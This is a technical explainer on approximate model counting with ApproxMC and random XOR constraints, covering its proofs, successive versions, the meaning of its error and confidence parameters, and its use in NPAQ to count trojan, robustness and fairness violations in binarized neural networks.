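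MIS typically found supports containing 1% to 10% of a formula's variables. For one formula with 78,650 variables, it found a support of 67 in about 42 minutes. With a five-hour limit, ApproxMC ran out of time on 36 of 112 formulas, but it finished all of them when it used the supports from MIS. People had suggested supports for 19 formulas, but 12 of those supports did not fix all the other variables.

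Meel reports a speed-up of two to three orders of magnitude, excluding the time MIS takes. Meel's table of running times includes three formulas that ApproxMC could finish without MIS.

| Formula | Time without MIS | Time to find the support | Counting time with it | Overall speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| squaring30 | 29,974 s | 192 s | 90 s | about 106 times |
| lss_harder | 13,117 s | 1,728 s | 120 s | about 7 times |
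| case_2_b12_1 | 1,449 s | 1 s | 213 s | about 7 times |

The search pays off most when someone counts the same formula repeatedly, or when counting would otherwise not finish at all.

Arjun, which Mate Soos and Kuldeep Meel published in 2022, is a newer tool for finding independent supports, and ApproxMC can use it as a preprocessor. Yang and colleagues switched it off for their 2025 experiments because it performed poorly on BNN formulas, probably because the input bits are already so few that little can be removed. A set of s bits can distinguish at most 2^s solutions. If 1% of the 2^96 trigger inputs in a trojan test gave the attacker's label, any independent support would need at least 90 bits. Searching a formula with millions of variables could then shorten the average XOR constraint from 48 variables to 45 at best.

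Those 2025 experiments used robustness formulas, which have fewer solutions and for which this limit is looser. But a pixel must stay in the support if two misclassified images differ only in that pixel. When hundreds of images within two pixel changes of the original are misclassified, this probably rules out removing most of the pixels.

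## How random parity constraints estimate a count

NPAQ's counting step uses random XOR constraints, which remove a known fraction of the solutions on average. The estimate's accuracy depends on how likely the constraints are to keep a given solution, and how likely they are to keep both solutions in a given pair.

### What one random XOR constraint does

To build an XOR constraint, the counter flips a fair coin for each variable in the projection set to decide whether to include it. One more flip decides whether an odd or even number of the included variables must equal 1. Because this last flip is fair, each solution satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2, whichever variables were included.

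Any two different solutions also survive independently of each other. For example, 001 and 011, the two inputs on which the tampered three-input network gives the attacker's output, differ only in x2. If the constraint includes x2, exactly one of them survives. If it leaves x2 out, which happens with probability 1/2, they are equally likely to both survive or both fail. Both therefore survive with probability 1/4, the product of their individual survival probabilities. The same holds for solutions that differ in many bits, because the constraint is equally likely to include an even or an odd number of those bits.

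This independence extends to any three solutions but not to every set of four. Together, the solutions 000, 001, 010 and 011 have an even number of ones in each position, so a parity constraint that keeps three of them always keeps the fourth.

With m constraints, each solution gets a list of m bits that records which constraints it satisfies. The rule that assigns these lists is a hash function, and the solutions with the same list form a cell. A family of hash functions is strongly 2-universal if, for any two different assignments x and y and any two lists α and β, a randomly chosen function h gives h(x) = α and h(y) = β with probability 2^(−2m). Independently drawn XOR constraints meet this condition. The word "strongly" distinguishes it from J. Lawrence Carter and Mark Wegman's original definition. *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting* (Meel and Akshay, 2020) points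 out that the original only required two assignments to share a list with probability at most 2^(−m).

### The size of a cell

Let N be the number of solutions and C the number that satisfy all m parity constraints. Each solution satisfies them all with probability 2^(−m), so the mean of C is N/2^m.

The variance of C is the sum of the variances of each solution's survival, plus a covariance for every pair. Pairwise independence makes all the covariances zero, so the variance is N·2^(−m)·(1 − 2^(−m)), which is slightly less than the mean. A cell with a mean size of 64 therefore has a standard deviation of at most 8, whatever the formula.

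This calculation involves at most two solutions at a time, so pairwise independence is enough. Full independence would need a separate coin flip for each of the N solutions, which no short constraint can express.

The mean and variance alone give a weaker bound on unlikely outcomes than fully independent survival would. By Cantelli's inequality, a cell of mean size μ contains at most βμ solutions with probability no greater than 1/(1 + (1 − β)²μ). For μ = 64 and β = 1/2, this bound is 1 in 17, while under full independence the probability would be less than 1 in 10,000. A single cell is therefore not reliable enough for a strong guarantee, so the counter repeats the experiment.

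### ApproxMC line by line

*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang et al., 2024) describes ApproxMC in the form it has had since 2016. The user supplies a formula, a projection set of n variables, a tolerance ε and an error probability δ.

1. Compute the threshold, 9.84(1 + ε/(1+ε))(1 + 1/ε)².
2. List solutions of the formula until there are no more or the list reaches the threshold. If the list stays below the threshold, return its exact length.
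3. Work out the number of rounds, t, from δ.
4. In each round, draw n − 1 random XOR constraints and put them in a fixed order.
5. Find the smallest m for which the first m constraints leave fewer solutions than the threshold.
6. Count those solutions. If there are c of them, record the estimate c·2^m. If no m below n works, record 2^n as a placeholder.
7. After t rounds, return the median of the recorded estimates.

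For ε = 0.8, the threshold is 71.96. Some versions of the program add one to the formula, so the limit appears as 72 in some places and 73 in others. The threshold rises to 155 for ε = 0.4 and 1,299 for ε = 0.1, so the computation needed grows quickly as the estimate gets tighter.

Lei, Takisaka and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* that ApproxMC's designers chose this formula to simplify the proof, not to make the program fast. The proof allows a cell's size to deviate from its mean by a fraction ε/(1+ε). The probability bounds multiply the square of this fraction by a cell size proportional to (1 + 1/ε)², so ε cancels and the same failure bounds work for every tolerance up to 1.

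Listing the solutions in steps 2, 5 and 6 takes one solver call per solution, with a blocking clause added after each, and usually a final call to show that none are left. Because step 4 fixes the order of the constraints, adding one can only remove solutions. If 16 constraints leave too many, any smaller number does too, so the counter can skip most values of m in step 5. ApproxMC first tries values near the previous round's m. If that fails, it doubles its step size until it passes the right value, then keeps halving the interval. It also keeps the solutions it has found, because any solution that satisfies the first 19 constraints also satisfies the first 18.

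Each round tests on the order of log n cells, and the number of solver calls per cell is at most the threshold. Tan and colleagues give the total as O(ε^(−2) · log n · log(1/δ)) calls. This bounds the number of calls but not the time each one takes.

### From a 36% failure rate to δ

A round fails if its estimate is outside the range from N/(1+ε) to N(1+ε). The proof compares the m at which the search stops with m*, the smallest m for which the mean cell size times 1 + ε/(1+ε) is at most the threshold. At m* the mean cell size is at least 4.92(1 + 1/ε)², and removing a constraint doubles it. Every failure falls under at least one row of this table.

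| Event | Probability at most |
| --- | --- |
| The cell is already below the threshold at m* − 3 | 1/62.5 |
| The cell at m* − 2 is too small | 1/20.68 |
| The cell at m* − 1 is too small | 1/10.84 |
| The cell at m* is too small or too large | 1/4.92 |

The four bounds add up to 0.36. The table has no row for overestimates before m*, because a cell count below the threshold, multiplied by so few cells, can't exceed the permitted range. If the search continues past m*, the cell at m* was too large, which the last row covers. The first bound needs ε ≤ 1. The original proof omitted this condition, which Tan and colleagues noticed when they checked the proof by machine.

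The median lies outside the permitted range only if at least half of the rounds fail, meaning that their estimates lie outside it. If each of t independent rounds fails with probability p, the chance of this is at most the sum of C(t, k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(t − k) over all k from (t + 1)/2 to t, for odd t. With p = 0.36, the sum is 0.217 for seven rounds and 0.189 for nine, so nine rounds are enough for the program's default δ of 0.2. The published formula for t, 17·log₂(3/δ) rounded up, would require 67 rounds. The program instead computes the sum and uses the smallest odd t for which it is at most δ.

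The median gives better protection than an average would, because a round whose search stops at the wrong m can give an estimate that is off by a large factor. One such estimate could pull the average out of range, but it moves the median only slightly or not at all.

### Two counts worked through

Suppose a formula has 2^24 solutions, about 16.8 million, and the threshold is 73. On average, 17 XOR constraints leave 128 solutions and 18 leave 64, so most rounds stop at 18. If the solver finds 61 solutions in that cell, the estimate is 61 × 2^18, or 15,990,784, which is 4.7% too low. In another round, the cell might contain 75 solutions. The solver stops listing at the 73rd, the counter adds a 19th constraint, and perhaps 37 solutions remain. The estimate is then 37 × 2^19, or 19,398,656, which is 15.6% too high. For ε = 0.8, the permitted range is 9.3 million to 30.2 million, so both estimates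 fall within it.

A search with no earlier result to start from might test 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 constraints, and then 24, 20, 18 and 17. Six of the ten cells reach the threshold and take 73 solver calls each. The other four, with 18, 20, 24 and 32 constraints, contain about 64, 16, 1 and 0 solutions, so the round takes roughly 520 calls, or fewer if the counter reuses solutions. A later round that starts at 18 may need to test only 17 and 18, which takes about 140 calls.

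The second example comes from a published trojan experiment, in which NPAQ printed 70.31% as the share of trigger inputs that gave the attacker's label. The images had 96 free bits. The percentage is consistent with a median round in which 45 solutions were left after 90 XOR constraints, because 45 × 2^90 divided by 2^96 is 45/64, or 0.703125. This is inferred from the printed percentage, and Baluta and colleagues do not report it. For an odd number of rounds, though, the median is one round's estimate, which must be a power of two multiplied by a whole number below 73, and 45 × 2^90 is the only such number that gives 70.31% of 2^96.

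If this reading is right, the nearest other results the counter could have printed with 90 constraints were 44/64 and 46/64, or 68.75% and 71.88%. The second decimal place comes from the division and does not reflect how precise the estimate is.

ApproxMC prints its estimate as a solution count multiplied by a power of two. In the tool's documentation, Soos, Gocht and Meel count the settings of seven variables that satisfy a single clause, "variable 3 or variable 4". The program finds at least 73 solutions without any constraint and 48 with one, and prints "48*2**1", which is 96. This is exactly right because the other five variables are free, so any constraint that includes at least one of them splits the solutions into two equal halves. Real formulas are rarely this regular, but the example shows that an estimate can be much more accurate than the guarantee, which has to cover every possible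 set of solutions.

### From Stockmeyer to the first ApproxMC

Stockmeyer's 1983 result used a deterministic procedure with access to an oracle more powerful than a SAT solver, although people now associate it with a randomized method. Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani then showed that a randomized procedure needs only answers to satisfiability queries. Meel and Akshay note that the three credited Stockmeyer with the idea.

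Their method relied on drawing solutions almost uniformly at random, and no program could do that for formulas with thousands of variables. A later tool, MBound, added XOR constraints to formulas much as ApproxMC does, but it gave only an upper or a lower bound on the count and depended on settings that were hard to choose. *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2013) presented ApproxMC, the first program for CNF formulas that offered an (ε, δ) guarantee and worked at a practical scale. One of its main changes was to make cell size depend only on ε, whereas an earlier theoretical method used cells whose size grew with the square of the number of variables.

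The 2013 version of ApproxMC tried the values of m in increasing order and drew new constraints for each one. To save time, later rounds started from the smallest m at which an earlier round had stopped, but the proof didn't cover this shortcut. With ε = 0.75, δ = 0.1 and 41 rounds, the program handled formulas with up to 33,000 variables. An exact counter finished 95 of the test formulas, and ApproxMC's estimate was within the permitted factor of 1.75 on all of them. Chakraborty and colleagues reported an overall error of about 4%, but they divided the sum of all errors by the sum of all counts, so this figure mostly reflects the formulas with the largest counts.

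### Faster versions

The second version, in 2016, introduced the fixed order of constraints. The number of cells tested per round then grew logarithmically, rather than linearly, with the number of variables.

In 2019, ApproxMC3 brought the largest reported speed-up without changing the counting algorithm. Its new solver, BIRD, kept each XOR constraint both in compact form and as ordinary clauses, so it could combine parity reasoning with its usual methods. ApproxMC3 solved 648 more benchmark formulas than ApproxMC2. On formulas that both versions finished and that took more than a second, it was 284 times faster on average. A few extreme cases can greatly raise a mean of ratios, so the typical gain may have been smaller. The fourth version, in 2020, further improved the handling of XOR constraints.

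Yang and Meel (2023) next changed the statistical analysis in *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting*. They observed that the median is too low only if at least half of the rounds are too low, and too high only if at least half are too high. Because errors in opposite directions do not combine to make the median wrong, the number of rounds depends on the larger of the two error probabilities. The old analysis instead used 0.36, a bound on the probability of either error.

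They then made low estimates rarer by rounding up small cells. For ε = 0.8, they count a cell with fewer than about 35 solutions as having 35. At m*, the rounded value always gives an estimate between N/√2 and N·√2, well inside the permitted factor of 1.8, so a cell at m* can no longer cause an underestimate. The probability that a round's estimate is too low falls to 0.157, the sum of the first three rows of the table above, and the probability that it is too high is at most 0.169.

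| δ, with ε = 0.8 | Rounds before rounding | Rounds with rounding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 117 | 19 |

The figures for δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001 come from Yang and Meel, and those for δ = 0.2 follow from the same bounds. In tests on 1,890 formulas, the new version, now called ApproxMC6, solved 204 more than ApproxMC4 and was about four times faster. High confidence now takes much less computation than it did when NPAQ appeared.

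### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Ecosyste.ms' *Approximate Model Counter* listing of the tool's public code still gives the version as ApproxMC6 and the date of the last change as December 2025. Researchers have since proposed three changes to the algorithm.

Lei and colleagues kept the algorithm but searched for the best parameters. They rewrote the correctness proof with the threshold and the rounding value as unknowns, derived the conditions under which it still holds, and minimized the product of the threshold and the number of rounds. For ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.001, their version, FlexMC, uses 13 rounds with a threshold of 52, while ApproxMC6 uses 19 rounds with a threshold of 72. FlexMC ran 1.65 times faster with these settings. For ε = 0.4, it was 2.46 times faster even though its threshold rose from 155 to 163, because the number of rounds fell from 37 to 13. Where an exact count was available,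 FlexMC's average error was 2.7% for ε = 0.8 and 1.4% for ε = 0.4.

ApproxMC7, introduced in *Towards Real-Time Approximate Counting* (Pote, Meel and Yang, 2025), reduces the threshold to one. It checks only whether a cell contains a solution, which takes a single solver call, and looks for the largest m at which the cell still contains one. It then estimates the count by multiplying 2^m by a constant that depends on ε. In one example with ε = 13 and about 13,000 variables, this took 17 solver calls instead of 336. Over 2,247 formulas, some of them from neural network verification, ApproxMC7 solved 271 more than ApproxMC6 and ran twice as fast.

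The method works only for ε greater than 1. Taking the median helps only if each kind of error has a probability below one half, and the proof doesn't establish this for smaller tolerances. An estimate that may be off by a factor of more than two is of little use for a trojan rate near 70%, but it could be enough to compare two networks whose counts differ a thousandfold.

The third proposal is a way to avoid unlucky constraints. The variance derived above is an average over all the ways of choosing variables, and a particular choice can have a much higher variance. If x1 equals x2 in every solution, a constraint on only those two variables keeps all the solutions or none of them. Thornton (2026), in *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions*, calculated the variance for individual choices on the outputs of real circuits and found that a few were extremely bad. Thornton proposes finding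 a few solutions first, then avoiding any set of constraints that implies a parity on which they all agree. The variance then never exceeds that of ordinary random constraints, so the guarantee still holds. In the tests, this method made a counter that used a single set of constraints miss the true count less often. Repeated rounds already protect against an occasional bad draw, so the method is most useful when rounds are few or slow.

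### Shorter XOR constraints

Parity (XOR) constraints slow a solver down because it can deduce nothing from one until it has fixed all but one of the variables, which means 49 variables for a constraint on 50. Zhao, Chaturapruek and colleagues (2015), in *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting*, add that parity constraints are fundamentally difficult for resolution, the form of reasoning SAT solvers use. On their own, parity constraints are easy to solve by Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for systems of linear equations, but they become difficult when combined with the clauses.

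Including each variable with a probability p below 1/2 shortens the parity constraints but increases the variance of the cell size. The mean stays the same because a fair coin still decides whether each constraint requires odd or even parity. Two solutions that differ in w bits now both satisfy or both violate a given constraint with probability (1 + (1 − 2p)^w)/2. For p = 0.1, this is almost exactly 1/2 when w is 48, but 0.9 when w is 1. Similar solutions therefore tend to land in the same cell, which makes cells too full or too empty.

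The minimum constraint length depends on how many constraints the counter needs. Zhao and colleagues proved that if the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables n, a length proportional to log n is necessary and sufficient for an estimate within a constant factor. With fewer constraints, each must be longer. These results apply as n becomes large, so they don't give a usable length for 96 bits.

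Meel and Akshay used sparse constraints to build ApproxMC5, a counter with a full (ε, δ) guarantee. Earlier bounds on the variance assumed an impossibly dense arrangement of solutions. Meel and Akshay instead showed that, among sets of a given size, tightly packed ones produce the greatest variance. The resulting bound let them make each successive constraint sparser than the last while keeping the variance below ρ times the mean, with ρ = 1.1 in their experiments. However, the proof requires larger cells. The constant 9.84 becomes 78.72ρ, so a cell may contain almost nine times as many solutions, all of which the solver has to find. They report significant speed-ups over ApproxMC4 on a set of 1,893 formulas, but users still have to switch sparse constraints on. According to the tool's documentation, these constraints can slow the solver down and are recommended for formulas with very many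 solutions.

Trojan formulas fit that description, although their constraints already contain only 48 variables on average. Robustness formulas fit it poorly because their solutions are packed about as tightly as possible. Two images that each differ from the same reference in at most two pixels differ from each other in at most four. With p = 0.1, if one of two images that differ in four pixels satisfies six constraints, the other also does with probability 12%, compared with 1.6% for ordinary constraints. There is also little to gain, because a 100-pixel image has only 5,051 variants within two changes, and about seven constraints leave few enough of them for the solver to list.

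## What the error and confidence parameters guarantee

ApproxMC's guarantee relates its estimate r to the true count N. For a tolerance ε and an error probability δ, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

N/(1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ N(1 + ε)

Baluta and colleagues ran NPAQ with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 except when testing other values, so at least 80% of runs should give an estimate between N/1.8 and 1.8N. The probability comes entirely from the random XOR constraints, since the network, the property and N stay the same from one run to the next.

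### From an estimate to a violation rate

An analyst knows r and wants N. Rearranging the inequality gives an interval around the estimate:

r/(1 + ε) ≤ N ≤ r(1 + ε)

Dividing the bounds on the count by the number of inputs in the query gives an interval for the violation rate. With ε = 0.8, a reported rate of 10% means that the true rate is between 5.6% and 18%. The upper end is 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 times the lower end, unless it is capped at 100%. The trojan estimate of 70.31% discussed earlier means only that the true rate is between 39.1% and 100%. For the lowest estimate in the same experiment, 0.15%, the interval is 0.08% to 0.27%.

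### Counting failures instead of successes

The permitted error is proportional to the count, so how informative the guarantee is depends on which outcome the formula describes. For an income network with one hidden layer, Baluta and colleagues report that changing a person's marital status from married to divorced left the prediction unchanged in 89.22% of cases. Under the guarantee, the true figure could be anywhere from 49.6% to 100%, so the estimate can't show whether the change affects none of the network's predictions or about half of them.

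The paper also reports that the prediction changed in 10.78% of cases, all in the same direction. This gives an interval of 6.0% to 19.4%, so between 80.6% and 94.0% of decisions stayed the same. The two estimates describe the same behaviour, but the second is far more informative.

For ε = 0.8, the interval for a rate v is about 1.24v wide, so counting the rarer outcome gives a narrower interval. The rarer outcome is usually the failure, but not always. If NPAQ had counted the trigger inputs that did not give the attacker's label and reported 29.69%, the attack's success rate would be between 46.6% and 83.5%, a narrower range than 39.1% to 100%.

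For a fairness query, the best formula states that the two predictions differ. An analyst can also estimate the count for each direction of the difference separately and add the results. The sum is within a factor of 1.8 if both estimates are, but the probability that at least one estimate fails can be as high as 2δ.

### When the count is exact

ApproxMC's count is exact when the formula has fewer solutions than the threshold, about 72 for ε = 0.8. The counter adds no XOR constraints in that case, so δ doesn't apply. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the count is zero, which proves that no input in the query fails.

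Exact counting of small solution sets matters most when the query covers few inputs. For the 5,051 variants of a 100-pixel image within two pixel changes, a count of up to 71 violations, or 1.4%, is exact. At ε = 0.1, the threshold is about a quarter of the variants. The four networks that Baluta and colleagues tested averaged 518 to 789 misclassified variants per image, so many of these counts would have been exact at ε = 0.1. In a trojan query with 2^96 inputs, by contrast, 71 solutions are a negligible share, and exact counting mainly helps to identify a true zero.

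Readers need the count itself to know whether a formula has no solutions, because a published percentage may have been rounded to zero. For the income network above, Baluta and colleagues report 0.00% for changes in the other direction. The query covers roughly 2 × 10^18 pairs of people, so a share that rounds to 0.00% could still include about 100 trillion pairs.

### Ranking two networks

If two queries cover the same number of inputs and network A's estimate is more than (1 + ε)² times network B's, A has more failing inputs, provided both estimates are within the tolerance. At ε = 0.8, the estimates must differ by a factor of more than 3.24. A's true count is then more than 1.8 times B's estimate, while B's true count is at most 1.8 times B's estimate. The ranking is correct with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is 60% at δ = 0.2 and 95% if δ is 0.025 for each run. If one of the counts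 is exact, a factor of more than 1 + ε is enough.

In one trojan experiment, NPAQ estimated an attack's success rate at 39.06% after one epoch (a pass through the training data), 13.67% after ten and 5.76% after thirty. The first and last estimates differ by a factor of 6.8, so the guarantee supports the conclusion that the attack became less effective over inputs as a whole. It doesn't support the same conclusion for epochs one to ten or ten to thirty separately, because those estimates differ by factors of only 2.9 and 2.4.

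The same test applies to the direction of a bias. Baluta and colleagues compared the two directions for three attributes in each of four income networks. The larger share is more than 3.24 times the smaller for marital status in all four networks, for gender in one, and for race in none, so the guarantee establishes the direction in 5 of the 12 cases.

The guarantee is too loose to settle any of Baluta and colleagues' robustness rankings. They conclude that their least accurate network has fewer misclassified variants than the other three for up to five changed pixels, but for up to two changed pixels their own averages are 561 for that network and 518 for another. For the same limit on changed pixels, the averages of any two networks differ by at most a factor of 1.74, and one of the two averages behind that figure covers only the 13 images out of 30 for which NPAQ finished. Ordinary networks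 and networks trained to resist adversarial inputs differ by at most a factor of 1.86, which is also too small a difference for the guarantee to confirm. Some of these rankings may still be correct.

### Many estimates at once

The parameter δ applies to each estimate separately. Baluta and colleagues' first robustness experiment used 480 formulas with δ = 0.2. If each run failed with the highest probability the guarantee allows, 96 of the 480 estimates would be outside their tolerance on average, and a reader could not tell which ones.

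To get a guarantee that covers all the estimates together, an analyst can divide the acceptable overall error probability by the number of queries and use the result as the error probability for each query. This works because the probability that at least one run fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, whether or not the runs are independent. The table lists how many rounds each formula would need at ε = 0.8, based on the single-round failure bounds derived earlier.

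| Goal | δ per formula | Rounds, older analysis | Rounds, ApproxMC6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each estimate holds with probability 80% | 0.2 | 9 | 3 |
| All 480 hold with probability 80% | 0.00042 | 137 | 21 |
| All 480 hold with probability 95% | 0.00010 | 169 | 25 |

Yang and Meel note that rounds take similar amounts of time, so the total time grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Under the older analysis, guaranteeing all 480 estimates would have taken about 15 times as long as the published experiment, in which 26 of the formulas exceeded a 24-hour limit. ApproxMC6 needs 21 rounds for the same guarantee, only 2.3 times as many as the older analysis required for a single estimate at δ = 0.2.

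An analyst who needs only five of the estimates can divide δ by five instead, but must choose the five before seeing the results, because estimates chosen afterwards for being striking are more likely to be ones that failed. An average over 30 images is within a factor of 1.8 if all 30 estimates are, but at δ = 0.2 the guarantee gives no useful lower bound on the probability that they all are.

### What a tighter tolerance costs

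Baluta and colleagues varied both parameters on three fairness formulas for a network with hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons. In the table, the intervals and ratios follow from ε, and the last three columns give NPAQ's running time in hours at δ = 0.2.

| ε | True rate if the estimate is 10% | Ratio needed to rank | Marital status | Race | Gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 5.6% to 18.0% | 3.24 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
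| 0.5 | 6.7% to 15.0% | 2.25 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 7.7% to 13.0% | 1.69 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% to 11.0% | 1.21 | 8.79 | 3.10 | 3.23 |

Reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 made counting 11 to 26 times slower, or about 16 times on average. For these formulas, 0.3 looks like a better compromise, since it roughly halves the ratio needed between two counts to rank them and takes only two to four times as long as 0.8.

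Lowering δ from 0.2 to 0.01 at ε = 0.1 made the race and gender queries almost five times slower, and the marital status query timed out. These results come from the 2019 counter, before ApproxMC6 reduced the running time needed for a small δ.

The estimates hardly changed. For any one formula, the natural logarithms of the counts differed by at most 0.10, or about 11% in the counts. This suggests that the estimates at ε = 0.8 were already much more accurate than the guarantee requires. But the test covered only three formulas, all for the same network, and repeated runs can reveal only random error, because a mistake in the formula itself would produce nearly the same wrong count every time.

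### How accurate the estimates are in practice

The published fairness results allow another check because, for each network and attribute, NPAQ's three fairness formulas together cover every pair of people exactly once, so the true shares add up to 100%. The 12 sums of the estimated shares range from 98.4% to 103.1% and differ from 100% by about one percentage point on average. The guarantee allows sums from 55.6% to 180%.

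This is good evidence for the largest shares (72% to 90%), because an error of a few percent in one of them would visibly change the sum unless another error cancelled it. It is much weaker evidence for the small shares, since a reported 2.07% could really be 3.7% and the sum would change by less than two points. The check would also miss an encoding mistake that affected all three formulas in the same way.

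Comparing estimates with exact counts is a stronger test. Yang and Meel did this for formulas from program synthesis, software analysis and counting competitions, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.001. The average error was 0.1, an eighth of the tolerance. Four estimates were slightly above the permitted range, which Yang and Meel attribute to a bug in the preprocessor Arjun rather than to chance.

*BDD4BNN* (2021) describes an exact counting method that represents a binarized network as decision diagrams. It reports exact counts for 115 robustness queries that NPAQ also finished when run with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. Only 89 of NPAQ's estimates (77%) were within the permitted range. The 26 misses alone don't contradict the guarantee. If each run failed with probability 0.2, one would expect 23 failures, and 26 or more would happen over a quarter of the time.

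A histogram in the conference version, by Zhang and others, shows that 67 of the 115 exact counts were within 10% of NPAQ's estimate. But 19 estimates were too low by a factor of more than 1.8, and the worst by a factor of about 160. (Zhang and others call these 19 overestimates, but their error formula and printed averages imply that they were too low.) For a median of nine rounds to be 160 times too low, at least five rounds must be too low by at least that much. Bad luck with the XOR constraints therefore probably doesn't explain most of the large errors, and the study doesn't offer another explanation.

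The two tools may have counted different things. Each network misclassified between one and six of the ten unmodified reference images. For variants of such an image, the number that the network labels as something other than the correct digit can be very different from the number it labels differently from the original.

The exact figures also appear inconsistent. For one network, the average share of misclassified inputs rises from 26% within three pixel changes to 97% within four. But another table in the same study implies that, for four of the ten images, at most 3% of inputs within four changes are misclassified, which would limit the average to about 68%. Until someone reruns both tools on the same formulas, the comparison is better evidence that the tools disagree than of how often ApproxMC fails.

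### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee applies to the solution count of a particular formula and assumes the counter works correctly. Independent programs can now check individual runs, but Yang and colleagues describe such a check as confirming correct execution "modulo randomness", so a run can pass and still give an estimate outside the tolerance because of an unlucky draw of random constraints.

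The count applies to a deployed network only if that network computes the same function as the formula, despite any differences in rounding or input preprocessing. The count also does not apply to the original full-precision network, because binarization can create errors as well as remove them.

The guarantee covers only the inputs included in the query. For example, a count of misclassified variants within two pixel changes of one image gives no bound for three changes or for another image. The count gives every input in the query equal weight, however unlikely it is to occur.

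Two networks with the same count can also differ in how easy their failures are to find. Suppose that flipping one particular pixel of a 100-pixel image always changes the label, whatever happens to the other pixels. If at most two pixels can be flipped, this produces 100 misclassified variants: one with only that pixel flipped, and 99 with a second pixel flipped as well. Another network might also have 100 misclassified variants, each with a different pair of pixels flipped. An attacker could find a failure in the first network by trying each pixel alone, but would have to search among 4,950 pairs to find one in the second. The count also gives every wrong label the same weight, even if some mistakes are much more harmful than others.

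A precise count is of little use if the property is badly chosen. An income network that predicts a low income for everyone is useless, but it never treats two people differently, so all its fairness violation counts are exactly zero, and no choice of ε and δ would reveal the problem.

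## Which inputs are counted and how they are weighted

A plain count gives every bit pattern the same weight, so dividing the number of failing inputs by 2^n, where n is the number of input bits, gives the probability that a network fails on an input chosen uniformly at random. Baluta and colleagues state this when they define the counting problem, and they leave other distributions to future work.

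### What a uniform input looks like

A 10 by 10 binary image drawn this way has about 50 white pixels scattered at random. Fewer than one such image in a billion has 20 white pixels or fewer, and even then the pixels rarely form strokes. Suppose that 10^15 of the roughly 1.3 × 10^30 possible images look like digits. Mislabeling all of them would raise a network's uniform violation rate by less than 10^−15, far too little for a count to detect.

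The census data has 48,842 records, but its 66 bits allow about 7 × 10^19 patterns, many of which match no real person. For example, the dataset has a "relationship" attribute with values such as "husband", so a fairness query that changes only "married" to "divorced" will produce inputs marked as both "divorced" and "husband". Uniform counting also gives every country of birth the same weight, although most people in the dataset were born in the United States.

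### Restricting the region

The simplest remedy is to add constraints that exclude unwanted inputs from both the failures and the total.

A Hamming ball keeps only inputs close to a real image but still weights them equally, so most of the weight lies at the edge. For a 100-pixel binary image, 4,950 of the 5,051 variants within two pixel changes differ in exactly two pixels. By contrast, if random noise flips each pixel independently with probability 1%, the most likely outcomes are one flip and no flips.

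An analyst can model this noise without a weighted counter, because all variants at the same distance are equally likely. The analyst counts the failures at each distance, divides by the number of variants at that distance, and averages these rates, weighting each by the probability of that many flips. Distances from zero to five cover 99.95% of cases. If every count is within a factor of 1.8 of its true value, so is the average over those distances.

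Fixing a trojan trigger is a much less useful way to restrict the region. The other 96 pixels are uniformly random, so nearly all the images in a trojan count are noise with a trigger added.

For the census data, NPAQ excludes three of the eight race codes because they don't represent any race. If the five categories use the codes 000 to 100, two clauses are enough to exclude the rest: the first and second bits are not both 1, and the first and third are not both 1. Without these clauses, three-eighths of the records covered by a query about gender would have invalid race codes.

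Constraints can also express knowledge about which attributes go together. In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (2022), Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues added such constraints to a tool that explains a prediction by testing variations of the input. For a bank's customer data, they used rules such as "a student is unmarried and under 35". Adding the rules replaced two of the five features the tool had ranked most important for one randomly chosen customer. This is only one example, but it shows that impossible records can affect a conclusion. The rules need to be chosen carefully, because some students are married or older than 35, and a count that excludes them can't reveal failures on their records.

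When the rules are complicated, the number of inputs that satisfy them is not known in advance, so the denominator of the violation rate must be counted separately. If both counts are estimated to within a factor of 1.8, their ratio is accurate only to within a factor of 3.24. An exact counter may be able to compute the denominator, because the formula for it does not include the network.

### Weighting the bits

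Constraints either include an input or exclude it, while weighted counting can make some inputs more likely than others. In its usual form, each bit has a probability of being 1, the weight of an input is the product of the probabilities of its bit values, and the weighted count is the total weight of all solutions. This count equals the probability that the property holds when the bits are drawn independently with those probabilities.

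In 2015, Chakraborty, Fried and colleagues, in *From Weighted to Unweighted Model Counting*, showed how to get a weighted count from an ordinary counter by adding variables. Suppose x1 should be 1 with probability 3/8. The method adds three fair bits, a1, a2 and a3, and requires

x1 ⇔ a1 and (a2 or a3).

The right-hand side, "a1 and (a2 or a3)", is true for 110, 101 and 111, which are three of the eight settings. It is called a chain formula and is built from the binary digits of the numerator, which are 011 for 3/8. Each digit except the last determines a connective, "and" for 0 and "or" for 1. From the inside out, a3 is true with probability 1/2, "a2 or a3" with probability 3/4, and the whole formula with probability 3/8.

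In the three-input trojan example, x3 is fixed at 1. If x2 stays fair, x2 and the three new bits together have 16 settings.

| Network | Trigger inputs with output 0 | Rate if x1 is fair | Settings with output 0 | Rate if x1 is 1 with probability 3/8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 001 | 1/4 | 5 | 5/16 |
| Tampered | 001 and 011 | 2/4 | 10 | 10/16 |

Every failing input has x1 = 0. Five of the eight settings of the new bits produce that value, so each failing input now counts five times.

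The new bits, unlike the encoder's helper variables, must be in the projection set because the number of duplicate solutions represents each input's weight. If the counter projected onto x1, x2 and x3 alone, it would merge the duplicates and return the unweighted counts, 1 and 2.

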